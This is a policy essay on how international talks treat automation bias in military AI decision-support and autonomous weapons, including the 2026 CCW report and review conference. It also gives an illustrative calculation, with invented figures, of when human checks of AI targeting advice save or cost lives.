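The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It says states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It is not legally binding, and it doesn't say how much bias is acceptable or how a state should test whether the training works.

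The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft by the talks' expert group, said that states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called for that part of the draft to become legally binding.

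The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, according to a United Nations transcript, one delegation was still defending provisions on automation bias, reliability, predictability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia and the United States insisted on changes, but doesn't list automation bias among the deletions. Measures against automation bias are harder to apply without the other provisions, because operators who don't know how reliable a system is can't judge how much to rely on it.

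Before the convention's review conference in November, seventy of its parties, a majority, supported negotiating a binding instrument. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

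Even a binding text might have little effect on decision support. The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. In a United Nations transcript, the chair distinguishes between a category of targets, within which the system chooses, and a specific group that personnel "have themselves determined". A building that staff choose from a software-generated list probably belongs to such a group, even if they spent only 20 seconds on it.

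The boundary may not be so firm. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that the report covers any "combination" of weapons and components. Some targeting software that analyses sensor data could therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon system, and fall under the rules, when its output feeds a weapon that needs no further human action, but not when it sends its list to an analyst.

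### When caution costs lives

Any remedy that takes time or makes people more sceptical can also lead to deaths, including those of civilians. Software that pointed out the airliner's rising altitude to the Vincennes captain might have saved 290 people, but only if he had believed it. Berger and colleagues found in their ten non-military datasets that people already reject much good advice.

Delay is not always harmful, since civilians may leave a building or a new image may reveal a mistake. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the case. In a simplified calculation, a check reduces expected harm if

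p × c × H > (1 − p) × D,

where p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches the error, H is the harm from acting on wrong advice, and D is the average harm from checking right advice, including the harm when the check leads staff to reject it.

Suppose that one recommendation in 20 is wrong and that a check catches 60 per cent of errors. The other figures are also invented.

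| Target | Deaths if the advice is wrong (H) | Expected deaths from checking right advice (D) | Deaths a check prevents, on average | Deaths a check causes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse listed for years | 10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Launcher about to fire | 2 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

Based on these figures, staff should check the warehouse and act quickly against the launcher. Using the same rule for both would lead to more deaths in one of the two cases. The calculation doesn't determine how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians', and commanders must still make any checks the law requires.

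For real decisions, the main obstacle is that almost no data on these quantities is public. Armed forces could estimate D from records of how many launchers fired and how many targets escaped while staff were checking, and how many of the escaped targets later did harm. They could estimate p from later assessments of a random sample of recommendations, including those that nobody acted on.

Armed forces could estimate how many errors a remedy prevents by assigning it at random in exercises with known answers and recording wrong approvals, wrong rejections and decision times. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent in the acceptance of wrong advice, a trial would need about 360 wrong recommendations in each group. If 5 per cent of recommendations were wrong, each group would need over 7,000 recommendations in total. Planting errors until one recommendation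 in five was wrong would cut that to about 1,800. The extra errors might make operators unusually suspicious, which a force could check by running a smaller group at the normal error rate.
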